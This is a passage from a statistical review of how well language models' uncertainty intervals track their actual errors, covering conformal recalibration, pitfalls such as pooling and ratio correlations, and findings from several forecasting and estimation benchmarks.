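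When a score only weakly separates correct answers from errors, filtering out the errors also discards many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives typical AUROC values of 0.70 to 0.85 for factual questions. In its simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding 52% of the correct answers. Even with an AUROC of 0.85, about 28% are lost.

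### How recalibration works

If a model's intervals are too narrow, the usual repair is conformal prediction, a method that uses past errors to adjust new intervals. Angelopoulos and Bates set out a version that works with any measure of uncertainty u, such as the half-width of a reported interval:

1. Collect the model's answers to n questions with known true values.
2. For each question, compute the score |true value − point estimate| / u.
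3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q̂.
4. For each new question, report the interval from estimate − q̂u to estimate + q̂u.

For a 90% interval and 99 calibration questions, q̂ is the 90th smallest score. If a new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, its score is equally likely to fall in any position among theirs. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than q̂, which is the condition for a hit. This argument doesn't assume a normal distribution or that u is informative. With a small calibration set, the actual coverage can differ a good deal from the target. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 questions, which typically brings the coverage of 90% intervals to between 88% and 92%.

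For B, q̂ would be 2.44 and her intervals would become A's. For the others, the method repairs overall coverage and little else:

- E's widths need to be 2.05 times as large. Her overall coverage rises to 90%, but this is an average of 99.9% on easy questions and 80% on hard ones, almost the same as C's.
- D's widths need to be 3.4 times as large. Her half-widths are then 3.4 and 13.5, still chosen by coin toss, and their average is about twice A's.

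D's average interval score gets slightly worse, from 20.6 to 21.3, because the extra width adds more to it than the extra hits take off. The multiplication doesn't change any width–error correlation, in ranks or in raw values. It brings the width–hit correlations of D and E closer to zero, to about +0.33 and −0.33. That shift comes from the new coverage, since neither forecaster has learned anything about her errors.

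Another kind of correction moves both ends of every interval outward or inward by the same amount. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) measures how far each true value lies outside its interval, counting distances inside as negative. It then takes the distance at the appropriate position in the sorted list, as before, and moves both bounds by that much. Epstein and colleagues used this additive correction in FermiEval, where answers are powers of ten.

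Adding a constant to every width also leaves the correlation between raw width and error unchanged, but it changes the ratio between widths. To bring B to 90% coverage this way, her bounds have to move outwards by 2.45. Her half-widths become 3.12 and 5.15, so her hard-question intervals are only 1.65 times as wide as her easy ones, down from four times. Her coverage is then 99.8% on easy questions and 80% on hard ones, and the correlation between her widths and hits drops from 0 to −0.33. B's only fault was a constant factor, but after this correction she looks like C with a little variation. With more than two widths, an additive correction can also change the correlation between log width and log error, and it can change the order of relative widths.

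The constant does little damage when the original intervals are nearly right, because it is then small. For example, Romano and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the bounds, and the resulting intervals had 88.5% coverage before correction, averaged over eleven datasets. After correction to 90% coverage, their average width was 1.40. Standard conformal prediction, which gives every case in a dataset the same width, averaged 2.16 at the same coverage. The corrected intervals were narrower because, even before the correction, the networks had learned which cases were hard.

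In *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026), a neural network's 90% intervals for British electricity prices contained 89.5% of the actual prices in 2025, but only 51% in the 123 hours when the price rose above £150 per megawatt-hour. Conformal correction with a fixed calibration set raised overall coverage to 91% but left coverage in those hours at 51%. A version that kept updating its calibration set raised coverage in those hours only to 55%. The paper's explanation is that the procedure moves the bounds "without supplying information about when a spike is likely".

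Part of that shortfall is unavoidable. Even an ideal forecaster's intervals miss more often when a researcher selects cases for their extreme outcomes, since the forecaster often had good reason to think those outcomes unlikely. But two other forecasting methods in the paper had clearly higher coverage in the same hours, so some of the spikes must have been foreseeable.

A researcher can also calibrate separately for different groups of questions. Doing this for the easy and hard questions would make C and E the same as A. But the researcher would be supplying the information about which questions are hard, so the corrected intervals would give no new evidence about what information C has.

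### Recalibrating language models

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, applied the multiplicative correction to language models. They asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for a point estimate and a 95% interval for each of 400 population statistics. They took 100 statistics from each of four datasets, which covered personality traits, Americans' health, health in different countries, and jobs and salaries. One question asked for the percentage of people in Germany who are extremely high in conscientiousness. Nine of the models could reason before answering, and the researchers varied the amount of reasoning. The other two models were controls.

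The 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and the reasoning effort. More effort led to wider intervals relative to the estimates, but across all the reasoning models it made no significant difference to coverage or accuracy. In a small preliminary experiment, web search made the estimates worse overall, raising the median error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 140% and that of Gemini 3 Pro by 77%.

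Larger models had better coverage, but this may be mainly because their estimates were closer, not because they had a better sense of their own uncertainty. The intervals of Claude Opus 4.5 contained the true value 42.6% of the time, and those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 only 9.5%. If errors follow a bell curve, Opus's intervals were about 4.7 times as wide relative to its errors. Haiku's median percentage error was about 3.9 times as large as Opus's, which accounts for most of that difference. The two models therefore probably gave intervals of fairly similar width relative to their estimates.

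Some errors also had a consistent direction. On percentages from the American health survey, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%. Widening the intervals around estimates that are consistently too low can restore coverage, but shifting the estimates upwards would restore it with much narrower intervals.

For the correction, Hobor and colleagues set aside 30% of the answers for each combination of model, effort level and dataset. They divided each error by the full width of the interval, found q̂ from these scores, and replaced each remaining interval with

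estimate ± q̂ × width

Coverage then came close to 95% for most combinations. The correction was multiplicative because the answers ranged from proportions to values in the thousands, so no single added constant could suit them all.

They report that q̂ was typically between 2 and 5 and conclude that the intervals had to be 2 to 5 times as wide. But under their formula, the new interval extends q̂ times the old width on each side of the estimate, so it is 2q̂ times as wide as the old one, or 4 to 10 times. For example, if a model estimates 40% with an interval of 35% to 45%, and q̂ is 3, the corrected interval runs from 10% to 70%. Its width grows from 10 percentage points to 60.

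The original coverage also fits the larger figure better. If errors follow a bell curve, reaching 95% coverage means widening the intervals by a factor of 3.4 when they start at 44%, and by a factor of 17 when they start at 9%. A factor of 2 would be right for intervals that started at 67% coverage and a factor of 5 for those that started at 31%, but none of the models got above 44%.

The individual values of q̂ are quite uncertain, because each dataset had 100 questions and so at most 30 answers for calibration. For a 95% interval, the required position among 30 scores is 31 × 0.95, which rounds up to 30. This makes q̂ the largest score in the set, and one very bad answer determines the correction for a whole dataset. By the formula that Angelopoulos and Bates give, a calibration set of this size leads to an average coverage of 97%, but about one such set in ten leads to less than 93%. Hobor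 and colleagues recommend at least 15 calibration answers. With 15, the required position is 16, which doesn't exist, so the method has no finite answer until there are 19. (In practice the error is slight, since using the largest of 15 scores still gives an average coverage of 94%.)

Within each combination of model, effort level and dataset, the correction multiplies every width by the same number, so it can't change how well the widths track the errors there. It can change this across datasets, because each dataset has its own q̂. If the datasets with larger errors get larger multipliers, the width–error correlation over all 400 questions could rise after recalibration, even though the model is no better at telling hard questions from easy ones within each dataset.

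## How scale, pooling and sampling distort the figure

Like recalibration, ordinary choices in study design can raise the correlation between width and error even when the model is no better at estimating its errors. They can also hide a real relationship. These choices include the scale of the numbers, the mix of questions, the treatment of refusals and the use of repeated runs. Some can change the correlation by several tenths.

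### What pushes it towards zero

A few enormous quantities can dominate Pearson's coefficient. Suppose a test has 100 questions. On 98 of them, the widths and errors are in the hundreds or thousands and rank in exactly the same order. The other two are about government budgets. One has a width of 10 billion and an error of 0.1 billion, and the other has a width of 1 billion and an error of 5 billion. Pearson's coefficient over all 100 questions is 0.11, because the values for the other 98 are practically zero on a scale of billions. Swapping the two budget errors would raise it to 0.997. Spearman's coefficient is above 0.999 in both cases. Qin and Andriushchenko take logarithms in their interval score to stop large quantities from dominating the average.

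When questions are nearly equal in difficulty, the ceiling on the correlation is lower and a forecaster's noise has more effect. Suppose a forecaster's log widths follow her log error scale, plus random noise with a standard deviation of τ = 0.5. Her log width and log error correlate at 0.60 on questions whose difficulty varies a lot (s = 1), but at only 0.10 on questions of similar difficulty (s = 0.25), although she judges her accuracy with the same precision. Dividing by the ceiling corrects for this only partly, giving 0.89 for the first set and 0.45 for the second, because the same noise is larger relative to the real differences in difficulty.

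Benchmark designers often narrow the range of difficulty by removing questions that a model could answer from memory, since these don't test estimation. But a very narrow interval would be right for these questions, so removing them also removes the easiest test of whether a model's intervals are narrower when its answers are more accurate.

Some models often report the same width for different questions. In *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*, Gong and Castro Fernandez (2025) gave GPT-4o the names and descriptions of two columns in a data table and asked it to predict the correlation between them, with a standard deviation to express its uncertainty. GPT-4o gave a standard deviation of 0.1 for 1,552 of 2,096 column pairs (74%). The 95% intervals built from its answers contained the actual correlation only 49% of the time.

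The researchers also built forecasts from the probabilities that the same model assigned to different answers. These forecasts did best on strong positive correlations and poorly on moderately negative ones. To see what the model would do with no information, the researchers gave it 50 pairs of columns named with random strings. It predicted a correlation of zero every time and a standard deviation of 0.1 in 46 of the 50 cases.

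Gong and Castro Fernandez suggest that the model's figure of 0.1 reflects sampling variation and leaves out its uncertainty about the true correlation. If two unrelated quantities are measured on 100 cases, the sample correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√99, or almost exactly 0.1. When they asked the model what sample size it was assuming, its response was 100 in all 50 tests.

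The model's explanation is weak evidence, however, because a sample size of 100 is as natural a default as a standard deviation of 0.1. If the true correlation is 0.9, the standard deviation for a sample of 100 is about 0.02, so a model that was calculating sampling error should have given much smaller figures for strong correlations. The benchmark contained many strong correlations, because nearly all of its pairs were drawn in equal numbers from each tenth of the range from −1 to 1. A fixed default explains the answers at least as well as a calculation does.

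Suppose a forecaster gives one standard width, equal to her average on the log scale, on a random 74% of questions and the ideal width on the rest. In logarithms, her correlation is √0.26 (about 0.51) times the ceiling. With s = 0.5, this habit lowers it from 0.41 to 0.21. The coefficient correctly describes the widths she reports, but she may know more about her errors than those widths show.

Refusals can remove the hardest questions from the sample, so a forecaster can get a lower correlation for recognising which questions she can't answer. If error scales vary with s = 1 and an ideal forecaster declines the hardest fifth of the questions, the ceiling on her correlation falls from 0.72 to 0.58 for raw values and from 0.67 to 0.57 for logarithms.

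*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) is a benchmark in which language-model agents estimate causal effects from synthetic data. It computes numerical errors only on valid answers and reports how many there were. On its harder exam, GPT-6 Astra gave valid answers to all 93 tasks that called for a number or an interval, while GPT-5.5 gave about 78, largely because it abstained on tasks that did have an answer. Across models, these mistaken abstentions were concentrated on problems with a hidden common cause, where an effect can look impossible to estimate when it isn't. The valid answers are therefore not a random sample of the tasks.

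Small samples often hide a real relationship, though they don't push the correlation in any particular direction. For a true correlation near zero, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of questions. That is about ±0.29 with 50 questions and ±0.06 with 1,000. If a forecaster's true correlation is 0.18, a study with 50 questions will produce a statistically significant result only about one time in four. Raising that to four times in five takes about 240 questions.

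### What inflates it

Researchers often divide both width and error by the true value so that they can compare questions about different quantities. Qin and Andriushchenko do this, as do Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*. The statistician Karl Pearson warned in 1897 that two ratios with the same denominator can be correlated even if the three underlying quantities are unrelated. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* derives the approximate size of this spurious correlation:

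r = v₃² / √((v₁² + v₃²)(v₂² + v₃²))

Here v₁ and v₂ are the coefficients of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of the two numerators, and v₃ is that of the shared denominator. If all three are equal, r is 0.5, and if v₃ is twice each of the others, r is 0.8. The textbook's example uses measurements of three human bones. Even if someone grouped the measurements in threes at random, the ratios of two of the bones to the third would have a correlation of about 0.5.

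Widths and errors both tend to be larger for larger quantities. This inflates the raw correlation between them, which is why both are divided by the true value. Division would remove the problem if both were exactly proportional to the true value apart from differences in difficulty. But a forecaster doesn't know the true value, so she can only scale her interval to her own estimate.

Suppose a forecaster always gives her estimate plus or minus 20%. If the true value is 100 and she estimates 110, her interval is 44 wide, so the relative width is 0.44 and the relative error is 0.1. If she estimates 300, the relative width is 1.2 and the relative error is 2. Larger overestimates raise both figures, while larger underestimates reduce the relative width and raise the relative error. For a positive quantity, the relative error of an underestimate can't exceed 1, but that of an overestimate has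 no upper limit, so overestimates tend to dominate the measured relationship between width and error.

If the logarithm of her estimate divided by the true value follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, her estimates are off by a factor of more than 2.7 about a third of the time. Over many questions, her relative width and relative error then have a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a Spearman correlation of 0.40. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlations are 0.75 and about 0.25. She doesn't know which of her estimates are worse, and all of the correlation comes from dividing by the true value.

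The effect reverses if a forecaster nearly always underestimates, as the models in Hobor and colleagues' tests tended to do on American health statistics. If the true value is 100, estimates of 90 and 30, each plus or minus 20%, have interval widths of 0.36 and 0.12 and errors of 0.1 and 0.7 as fractions of the true value, so the larger error comes with the narrower interval.

Using the midpoint of the interval as the estimate links error to width more directly, because the same two bounds determine both the midpoint and the width. Suppose a model gives a median of 110 and an interval of 90 to 140 for the silver deficit, whose true value is 117.6 million ounces. The midpoint is 115, so its error is 2.6. If the model mistakenly writes 1,400 instead of 140, the width rises from 50 to 1,310 and the midpoint's error rises to 627.4. The median's error is 7.6 in both cases.

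One such slip can produce a nearly perfect Pearson correlation. If widths and errors are unrelated across 99 other questions, with widths averaging about 50 (standard deviation 10) and errors averaging about 10 (standard deviation 8), adding the faulty interval raises Pearson's coefficient from 0 to 0.99, but Spearman's only to about 0.03.

Using ranks doesn't prevent the more systematic form of this problem. People and models often set bounds on large quantities by multiplying and dividing their estimate by a factor, which puts the upper bound further from the estimate than the lower bound. Suppose the true value is 100 and a forecaster estimates 100 twice, first with an interval of 50 to 200 and then with one of 10 to 1,000. The midpoints are 125 and 505, with errors of 25 and 405. A wider interval of this kind has a larger midpoint error even if the estimate is no worse. Qin and Andriushchenko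 use the midpoint, although their prompt also asks for a median. Using the median would have avoided this problem.

### Pooling tasks and repeated runs

Pooling different kinds of task can create a correlation between interval width and error that doesn't exist within any one kind. The lecture slide *Pearson's Shock* quotes Pearson's conclusion that a mixture of different groups will show some correlation even if each group has none, and that this "may properly be called spurious".

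The correlation of 0.56 for Forecaster A, the ideal one in the earlier table, comes entirely from such a mixture. If her easy and hard questions differed by a factor of ten instead of four and she adjusted her widths to match, it would rise to 0.64. Within either group of questions, her widths are all the same and provide no information about her errors. Her widths do reflect a real difference in difficulty between the groups, but a rule with two entries would capture it. Brenne and Meske acknowledge that their correlations may partly reflect this sort of difference between tasks. Mixing answers given at different confidence levels also distorts the correlation, because the requested level should change the widths but not the errors.

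Pooling can also hide a difference, as it does in CausalDS when intervals that contain the true value are compared with those that miss it. The benchmark's datasets come from known equations, so every estimable effect has an exact true value. Some datasets are clean, while in others the agent sees important variables only through noisy measurements, at several levels of severity. Leban and colleagues collected 2,231 nominal 95% intervals from twelve models. Only 39% contained the true value, and coverage fell from 79% on clean data to 29% on the noisiest.

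The table gives the median width of hits and misses, normalised to make different effects comparable.

| Data | Median width of hits | Median width of misses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All intervals pooled | 0.074 | 0.065 | 1.14 |
| Hard (noisy measurements) | 0.062 | 0.048 | 1.29 |
| Severe (noisiest measurements) | 0.165 | 0.098 | 1.68 |

Within the two noisiest levels, intervals that contained the true value (hits) were clearly wider than those that did not (misses). In the pooled comparison, hits and misses have almost the same width, which could suggest that giving a wider interval hardly helped. Leban and colleagues call this "the wrong statistic" because most misses come from the noisier datasets, where intervals are wider whether or not they contain the true value. This raises the typical width of the misses, while the many hits on clean data lower the typical width of the hits.

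Even the comparison within levels doesn't show that the models' interval widths tracked their errors. Forecaster D chose her widths by coin toss, and her wider intervals also contained the true value more often. In 72% of the intervals that missed the true value, the point estimate and the midpoint were both within 25% of it, but the interval was too narrow. The median interval in this group would have had to be 2.7 times as wide to contain the true value. In another 27%, the point estimate was further from the true value, and the intervals would have had to be about seven times as wide.

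Counting repeated runs of the same question as independent makes the correlation look far more certain than it is, though it doesn't necessarily raise the correlation. In CausalDS, rerunning a typical task from scratch barely changed the error of an agent's point estimate, so a second run added almost no information about whether wide intervals go with large errors. There were exceptions, such as a task with a true effect of 0.42 on which Claude Opus 4.8 estimated 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 in three runs.

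A rough formula for the number of independent answers that a set of repeated runs is worth is

N / (1 + (m − 1) × a × b)

where N is the total number of answers, m is the number of runs per question, and a and b are the shares of the variation in width and in error that come from differences between questions. Brenne and Meske ran each of eight tasks 30 times, which gives 240 answers per model. If differences between tasks account for half of the variation in widths and nearly all of the variation in errors, these are worth about 15 independent answers. The 95% margin for a correlation near zero is then about ±0.5 instead of ±0.13. More runs would hardly reduce it, but more questions would.

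### A sound procedure

The following steps, in order, deal with most of these problems:

1. Ask the model for a point estimate as well as the two bounds, and measure the error from that estimate. Report how many questions the model refused and, if possible, what kind they were.
2. Put widths and errors on a logarithmic scale, or use ranks. With bounds l and u, estimate m and true value y, the width is log(u/l) and the error is |log(m/y)|. A silver forecast of 100 with an interval of 70 to 150 has a width of 0.76 and an error of 0.16. On this scale, the forecaster who always gives plus or minus 20% has the same width on every question, so she gets no credit. Spearman's coefficient then limits the influence of extreme answers. Where quantities can be zero or negative, logarithms don't work, and it is better to rank the raw widths and errors among questions about similar quantities.
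3. Compute the correlation within each type of task and average the results, giving more weight to types with more questions. Reporting the pooled correlation next to this average shows how much of it comes from differences between types.
4. Estimate the margin of error by resampling questions. Draw questions at random with replacement within each type, keep all runs of a question together, recompute the average correlation, and repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives the range.
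5. Compare the result with a permutation baseline, which is the correlation that remains after shuffling the widths among questions of the same type.

Leban and colleagues used the resampling in step 4 for their overall scores. They redrew each exam's tasks 10,000 times within scoring categories and averaged the scores of all three runs on each redrawn exam. On the 100-task exam, they could not reliably order the models ranked second to seventh, although a table of average scores would seem to order them.

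If a researcher shuffles the widths in step 5 after dividing them by the true values, she breaks the artificial link along with any real one, and the baseline is close to zero. Instead, she should express each pair of bounds as multiples of the model's estimate, such as 0.7 and 1.5 for the silver forecast. She should then shuffle these pairs, rebuild an interval around each original estimate, and repeat the whole calculation, including any division by the true value. If there are repeated runs, she should move all the pairs from one question together.

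Shuffling is most useful for relative widths and errors, which a researcher may need for comparison with earlier studies. The forecaster who always gives plus or minus 20% has intervals that run from 0.8 to 1.2 times her estimate, so shuffling these multiples changes nothing. If her estimates vary as in the first example above, her observed Spearman correlation and the baseline are both 0.40. A model that scored 0.40 in the same test would have to be compared with that baseline rather than zero.

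## What studies of language models have found

Most studies of language models' intervals measure coverage and don't relate width to error. Epstein and colleagues tested models on 500 questions whose answers are powers of ten, so widths and errors are already on a logarithmic scale, but the study reports only coverage and interval scores. Hobor and colleagues measured both coverage and relative width but didn't correlate width with error. Three studies do compare width with error, but in each of them the wording of the prompt may have affected which questions got wide intervals.

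### Eight questions, thirty answers each

Brenne and Meske tested whether averaging many answers from language models reduces error, as averaging a crowd's guesses does. They asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight questions, 30 times each, and requested a best estimate with a 90% interval. Five questions were Fermi problems, which call for a rough estimate of a quantity that is hard to look up, such as the amount of blood donated in a day. For the other three, the models had to estimate a later figure for a company from its past figures, without being told that the company was Google, Amazon or Disney+.

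Brenne and Meske divided each interval's width and error by the true value, then computed Spearman's correlation between the two over each model's 240 answers. It was 0.568 for GPT-5, 0.509 for Claude and 0.283 for Gemini. For a mixed set with ten answers from each model to each question, it was 0.466. (The abstract gives the lowest value as 0.242, which doesn't match the results table.) The share of intervals that contained the true value followed the same order, at 74% for GPT-5, 66% for Claude and 54% for Gemini. Brenne and Meske conclude that the models have some awareness of their own uncertainty.

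The eight questions differed enormously in difficulty, as the average errors show.

| Question | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly income worldwide | 19% | 13% | 29% |
| Cost of rebuilding the New York subway | 135% | 42% | 421% |
| Restaurant spending per person | 17% | 30% | 23% |
| Petrol a car uses in its lifetime | 42% | 88% | 24% |
| Units of blood donated per day | 20% | 65% | 17% |
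| Google share price | 18% | 14% | 23% |
| Amazon share price | 18% | 23% | 26% |
| Disney+ subscribers | 0.9% | 2.5% | 2.3% |

Suppose a model gave all its answers to a question the same relative width, proportional to its average error on that question. The formula for logarithms gives a correlation of about 0.76 between such widths and GPT-5's errors, 0.77 for Gemini's and 0.69 for Claude's, all higher than the correlations Brenne and Meske found. A model could therefore reach their figures by giving relatively wider intervals for the subway than for next quarter's subscribers, which are easier to estimate, even if its widths didn't track which of its 30 answers to the same question were worse. Brenne and Meske acknowledge that this is possible and that dividing by the true value can't rule it out.

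For GPT-5, most of this variation comes from two questions, about the subway and Disney+. Without them, its average errors range only from 17% to 42%, and the same calculation gives 0.28 instead of 0.76. The subway question is also a poor test of error, because nobody has rebuilt the subway and the "true" value of $450 billion is itself an estimate, taken from the reference solution to a Fermi problem. The largest errors of GPT-5 and Gemini are measured against that estimate.

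Brenne and Meske also used different prompts for the two kinds of question. They told the models that the Fermi problems were difficult and that a perfectly accurate answer wouldn't be possible, but left this warning out for the company questions, where errors were smaller on average. If the warning alone made the models widen their intervals, it would have produced a positive correlation between width and error.

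Even so, the results give some evidence of real differences in width. Claude's estimates of daily blood donations were off by 65% on average, yet 97% of its intervals contained the true value. Its typical estimate was 75,000 units and the true value was 40,700, so an interval around that estimate had to extend down by 84% of the true value to contain it. On Disney+ subscribers, Claude's average error was 2.5% and half its intervals missed, so the intervals that missed extended at most about 5% towards the true value on average. Claude therefore gave much wider intervals when it had no data than when it could extend a series of past figures.

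The 30 runs add little to this. Claude's estimates of the Amazon share price were off by about $42 on average, with a standard deviation of $6.61, so the error was similar in nearly every run. The reported significance levels (p < 0.001) don't account for this repetition. If the eight questions are the unit of analysis, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level. The differences between the three models could also change with another eight questions.

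The correlation between width and error within a single question wouldn't show whether width tracks error either. If a model's widths are proportional to its estimates, the correlation is positive on a question where the model tends to overestimate, such as the subway for GPT-5, and negative on one where it tends to underestimate, such as the share prices.

### A thousand forecasting questions

QuantSightBench, a benchmark by Qin and Andriushchenko, has 1,000 distinct questions. Their outcomes became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the knowledge cutoffs of the 11 models tested. In the main setting, a model could search a collection of about 320,000 articles before giving a lower bound, a median and an upper bound.

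No model reached the nominal 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage, 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest, 61.5%. If errors follow a bell curve, Gemini's intervals would have to be about 1.3 times as wide to reach 90%, and DeepSeek's about 1.9 times as wide. Hobor and colleagues' models needed much larger corrections.

Qin and Andriushchenko plotted relative interval width against mean relative error and found a positive trend for all 11 models. They conclude that the models adjust their interval widths to the difficulty of the question to some degree. They say the strength of the relationship varies considerably between models, but give no correlation coefficient.

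Part of the trend is arithmetic, because width and error are both divided by the true value, and error is measured from the interval's midpoint. For a quantity that can't be negative, the midpoint is at least half the width. If an interval is ten times as wide as the true value, its midpoint is therefore at least five times the true value, and the error is at least 400%, even if the model's median is exactly right.

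The plot also shows mean errors, and a clear trend in averages is compatible with a weak correlation across single questions.

The instructions to the models also matter here. Qin and Andriushchenko told them to fall back on prior knowledge "with wide intervals" if a search found no relevant articles. For some questions, the articles probably contained something close to the answer. One question asked how many deaths had been confirmed by October 2025 in the June 2025 crash of Air India Flight 171, and the searchable news ran until August. A model that followed the instruction would give a narrow interval when an article stated the death toll and a wide one when it found nothing, which would produce a positive trend between width and error. This is useful in a forecaster, but it requires only checking whether the search succeeded.

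Coverage offers another way to examine the same behaviour without relying on midpoints. Across all the models, it fell from about 86% on questions where they searched for one round to 65% on questions where they searched for five. Qin and Andriushchenko think that models searched longer when a question was harder. If the errors follow a bell curve, this fall means that the typical error, relative to the interval's width, was about 1.6 times as large after five rounds as after one. If the models widened their intervals on the five-round questions, they didn't widen them enough, like Forecaster E in the earlier example.

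The same happened with large quantities. Most models had coverage above 80% when the answer was between 1 and 10, but below 65% when it was over 100,000. Both patterns are compatible with a positive correlation between width and error, because E's correlation was as high as the ideal forecaster's.

### Statistics about health, finance and jobs

In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models for whole probability distributions instead of intervals. Their 178 questions came from three datasets, with 74 questions on the health of Americans, 61 on company finance and 43 on jobs. Most were about the average of some quantity in a randomly chosen subgroup, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Such figures are unlikely to appear in a model's training data. The model chose a type of distribution and its parameters,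 and the standard deviation takes the place of interval width.

For each model, Renda and colleagues computed the rank correlation between stated uncertainty and accuracy. They found that uncertainty was a good indicator of accuracy in the health data, but "not necessarily" in the finance or jobs data. The correlations differed more between datasets than between models, though the coefficients are shown only as colours in a chart. In their abstract, they call the relationship between accuracy and confidence weak in all cases, which is hard to reconcile with the health result. Of the direct tests discussed here, this one comes closest to reporting a correlation near zero.

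The datasets differ in a way that could explain the pattern. Renda and colleagues built the health questions from 14 overall averages, the finance questions from four and the jobs questions from one, the midpoint salary. If they correlated spreads and errors in their original units, the mix of units would strengthen the correlation for the health questions. An estimate of a proportion can't be wrong by more than 1, while an estimate of average cholesterol can easily be wrong by 10 milligrams per decilitre. Any model that scaled its uncertainties to the units would then state larger uncertainties where its errors were larger. The jobs questions would not show this effect because they are all about salaries.

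Salary questions are probably also more alike in difficulty. If their error scales have s = 0.25, the highest possible correlation between log width and log error is 0.22. With 43 questions, the margin of error around zero is about ±0.31. Even a forecaster who knew her error scale on each question exactly would get a statistically significant correlation only about three times in ten, and would get a zero or negative one about one time in twelve. A weak correlation in the jobs data is therefore little evidence about a model's self-knowledge.

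For finance, the prompt is another possible cause. A log-normal distribution suits strongly skewed quantities such as start-up funding. One of the prompts in *OpenEstimate* gives 0.2 to 1.0 as the typical range for this distribution's spread parameter and shows the ranges that result from values of 0.3 and 0.5. A model that adopted one of these examples as a default would state nearly the same relative uncertainty for every company statistic, much as GPT-4o did with its standard deviation of 0.1 in Gong and Castro Fernandez's test. Renda and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked for percentiles and found no consequential difference in performance. That doesn't rule out the prompt as a cause, because the correlation could change while overall performance stayed the same.

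In these data as well, better calibration did not come with a stronger correlation between uncertainty and accuracy. Compared with estimates from five randomly drawn cases, the models' uncertainty was reasonably well calibrated for jobs and less so for health, but it was a better guide to accuracy for health.

This study also tested older models than the other two did: GPT-4o, o3-mini, o4-mini, Qwen3-235B and two versions of Llama 3. The researchers excluded the smaller Llama from most of the analysis because it misread units.

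### Counting, share prices and customer service

In *Know What You do not Know* (2025), versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 counted objects in difficult pictures and gave 95% intervals for their counts. Coverage was mostly below 25%. If the errors followed a bell curve, such intervals would have to be at least six times as wide to reach 95% coverage. The models' single guesses were often fairly close, so the low coverage came largely from very narrow intervals. The models seldom declined to answer the counting questions, although an exact count was impossible for one picture, which showed bamboo with its trunks out of sight.

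*CAPTURe* (2025) tests whether models can count objects in a regular pattern when something hides part of it. The researchers measured the confidence of one model, Qwen2VL, by asking for it and by taking 20 answers to each question and calculating the share that matched the most common one. By both measures, confidence was slightly lower where the counting error was larger, as it should be, though there were exceptions when part of the pattern was hidden. Both measure confidence in a single count rather than the width of an interval. The researchers present the result as a reliability curve, which normally averages over groups of answers, so a slight trend suggests that confidence separated good counts from bad ones only weakly.

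Financial forecasts have produced much better coverage. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2024) reports GPT-4's 80% intervals for the next month's return on individual shares, across 9,959 combinations of share and month. Returns were above the interval 12.7% of the time and below it 10.4%, so coverage was about 77%. In an earlier survey that the paper cites, company executives' 80% intervals for the market's return contained the actual return only 36% of the time.

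GPT-4's intervals were also about as wide as those from the historical record, averaging 23.4 percentage points against 25.5. These figures don't show whether GPT-4 gave wider intervals to the more volatile shares, because a model that gave every share the same interval of about this width could have similar coverage.

In *RehearsalBench*, Siddiqui and Perera (2026) had ten models forecast what would happen if a bank changed how it runs its call centre. The banks were simulated, so the researchers could compute the true effect of each change. Every model gave point estimates and intervals for the same changes. On average, the models predicted the direction of each effect correctly but overstated the size of several. They predicted that introducing an AI voice agent would increase repeat calls by about five times as much as it did.

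Siddiqui and Perera also ranked the models on 33 real changes at organisations. This ranking closely matched the one from the simulations, and they attribute the match partly to how well the models judge their own uncertainty. However, this result only compares models with each other. A model could rank well on both sets because it gives wider intervals on every question, even if they are not especially wide where its errors are largest. The experiments on people showed that comparing forecasters and comparing questions can lead to opposite conclusions.

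The newest models in this report with published intervals are in CausalDS, a benchmark on which Leban and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and others. The agents analyse a table of data with ordinary statistical software. An interval's width can come from a standard formula applied to the data, so it may reflect the choice of method more than the model's own confidence in its answer. Leban and colleagues grade the intervals with an interval score, which doesn't show whether wider intervals had larger errors.

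The direct tests of width against error cover models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but no model released since the middle of 2026. In QuantSightBench, newer models generally had better coverage than older ones from the same company, but coverage can improve without any change in the correlation between width and error.

### How common are correlations near zero?

Weak correlations also occur in systems designed to produce intervals. *Conformal Prediction via Regression-as-Classification* (2024) describes a method that learns from data which values are likely and uses past errors to guarantee coverage. The paper plots the size of each error against the length of the interval and reports no strong correlation. The table lists the language-model studies that come closest to a direct test.

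| Study | Questions | Measure | Correlation | Main threat to its reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brenne and Meske | 8, each asked 30 times per model | Spearman, relative width and relative error | 0.57 (GPT-5), 0.51 (Claude Sonnet 4.5), 0.28 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Differences in difficulty between eight questions |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | 1,000 | Plot of relative width against mean relative error | Positive for all 11 models, no coefficient | Errors measured from midpoints, and both axes divided by the true value |
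| Renda and colleagues | 178 in three datasets | Spearman, stated uncertainty and accuracy | Good for health, unclear for finance and jobs, no printed coefficients | Few questions per dataset, and different mixtures of quantities |
| *CAPTURe* | Pictures of patterns, some partly hidden | Confidence and counting error | Slightly lower confidence with larger errors | Confidence scores instead of widths |

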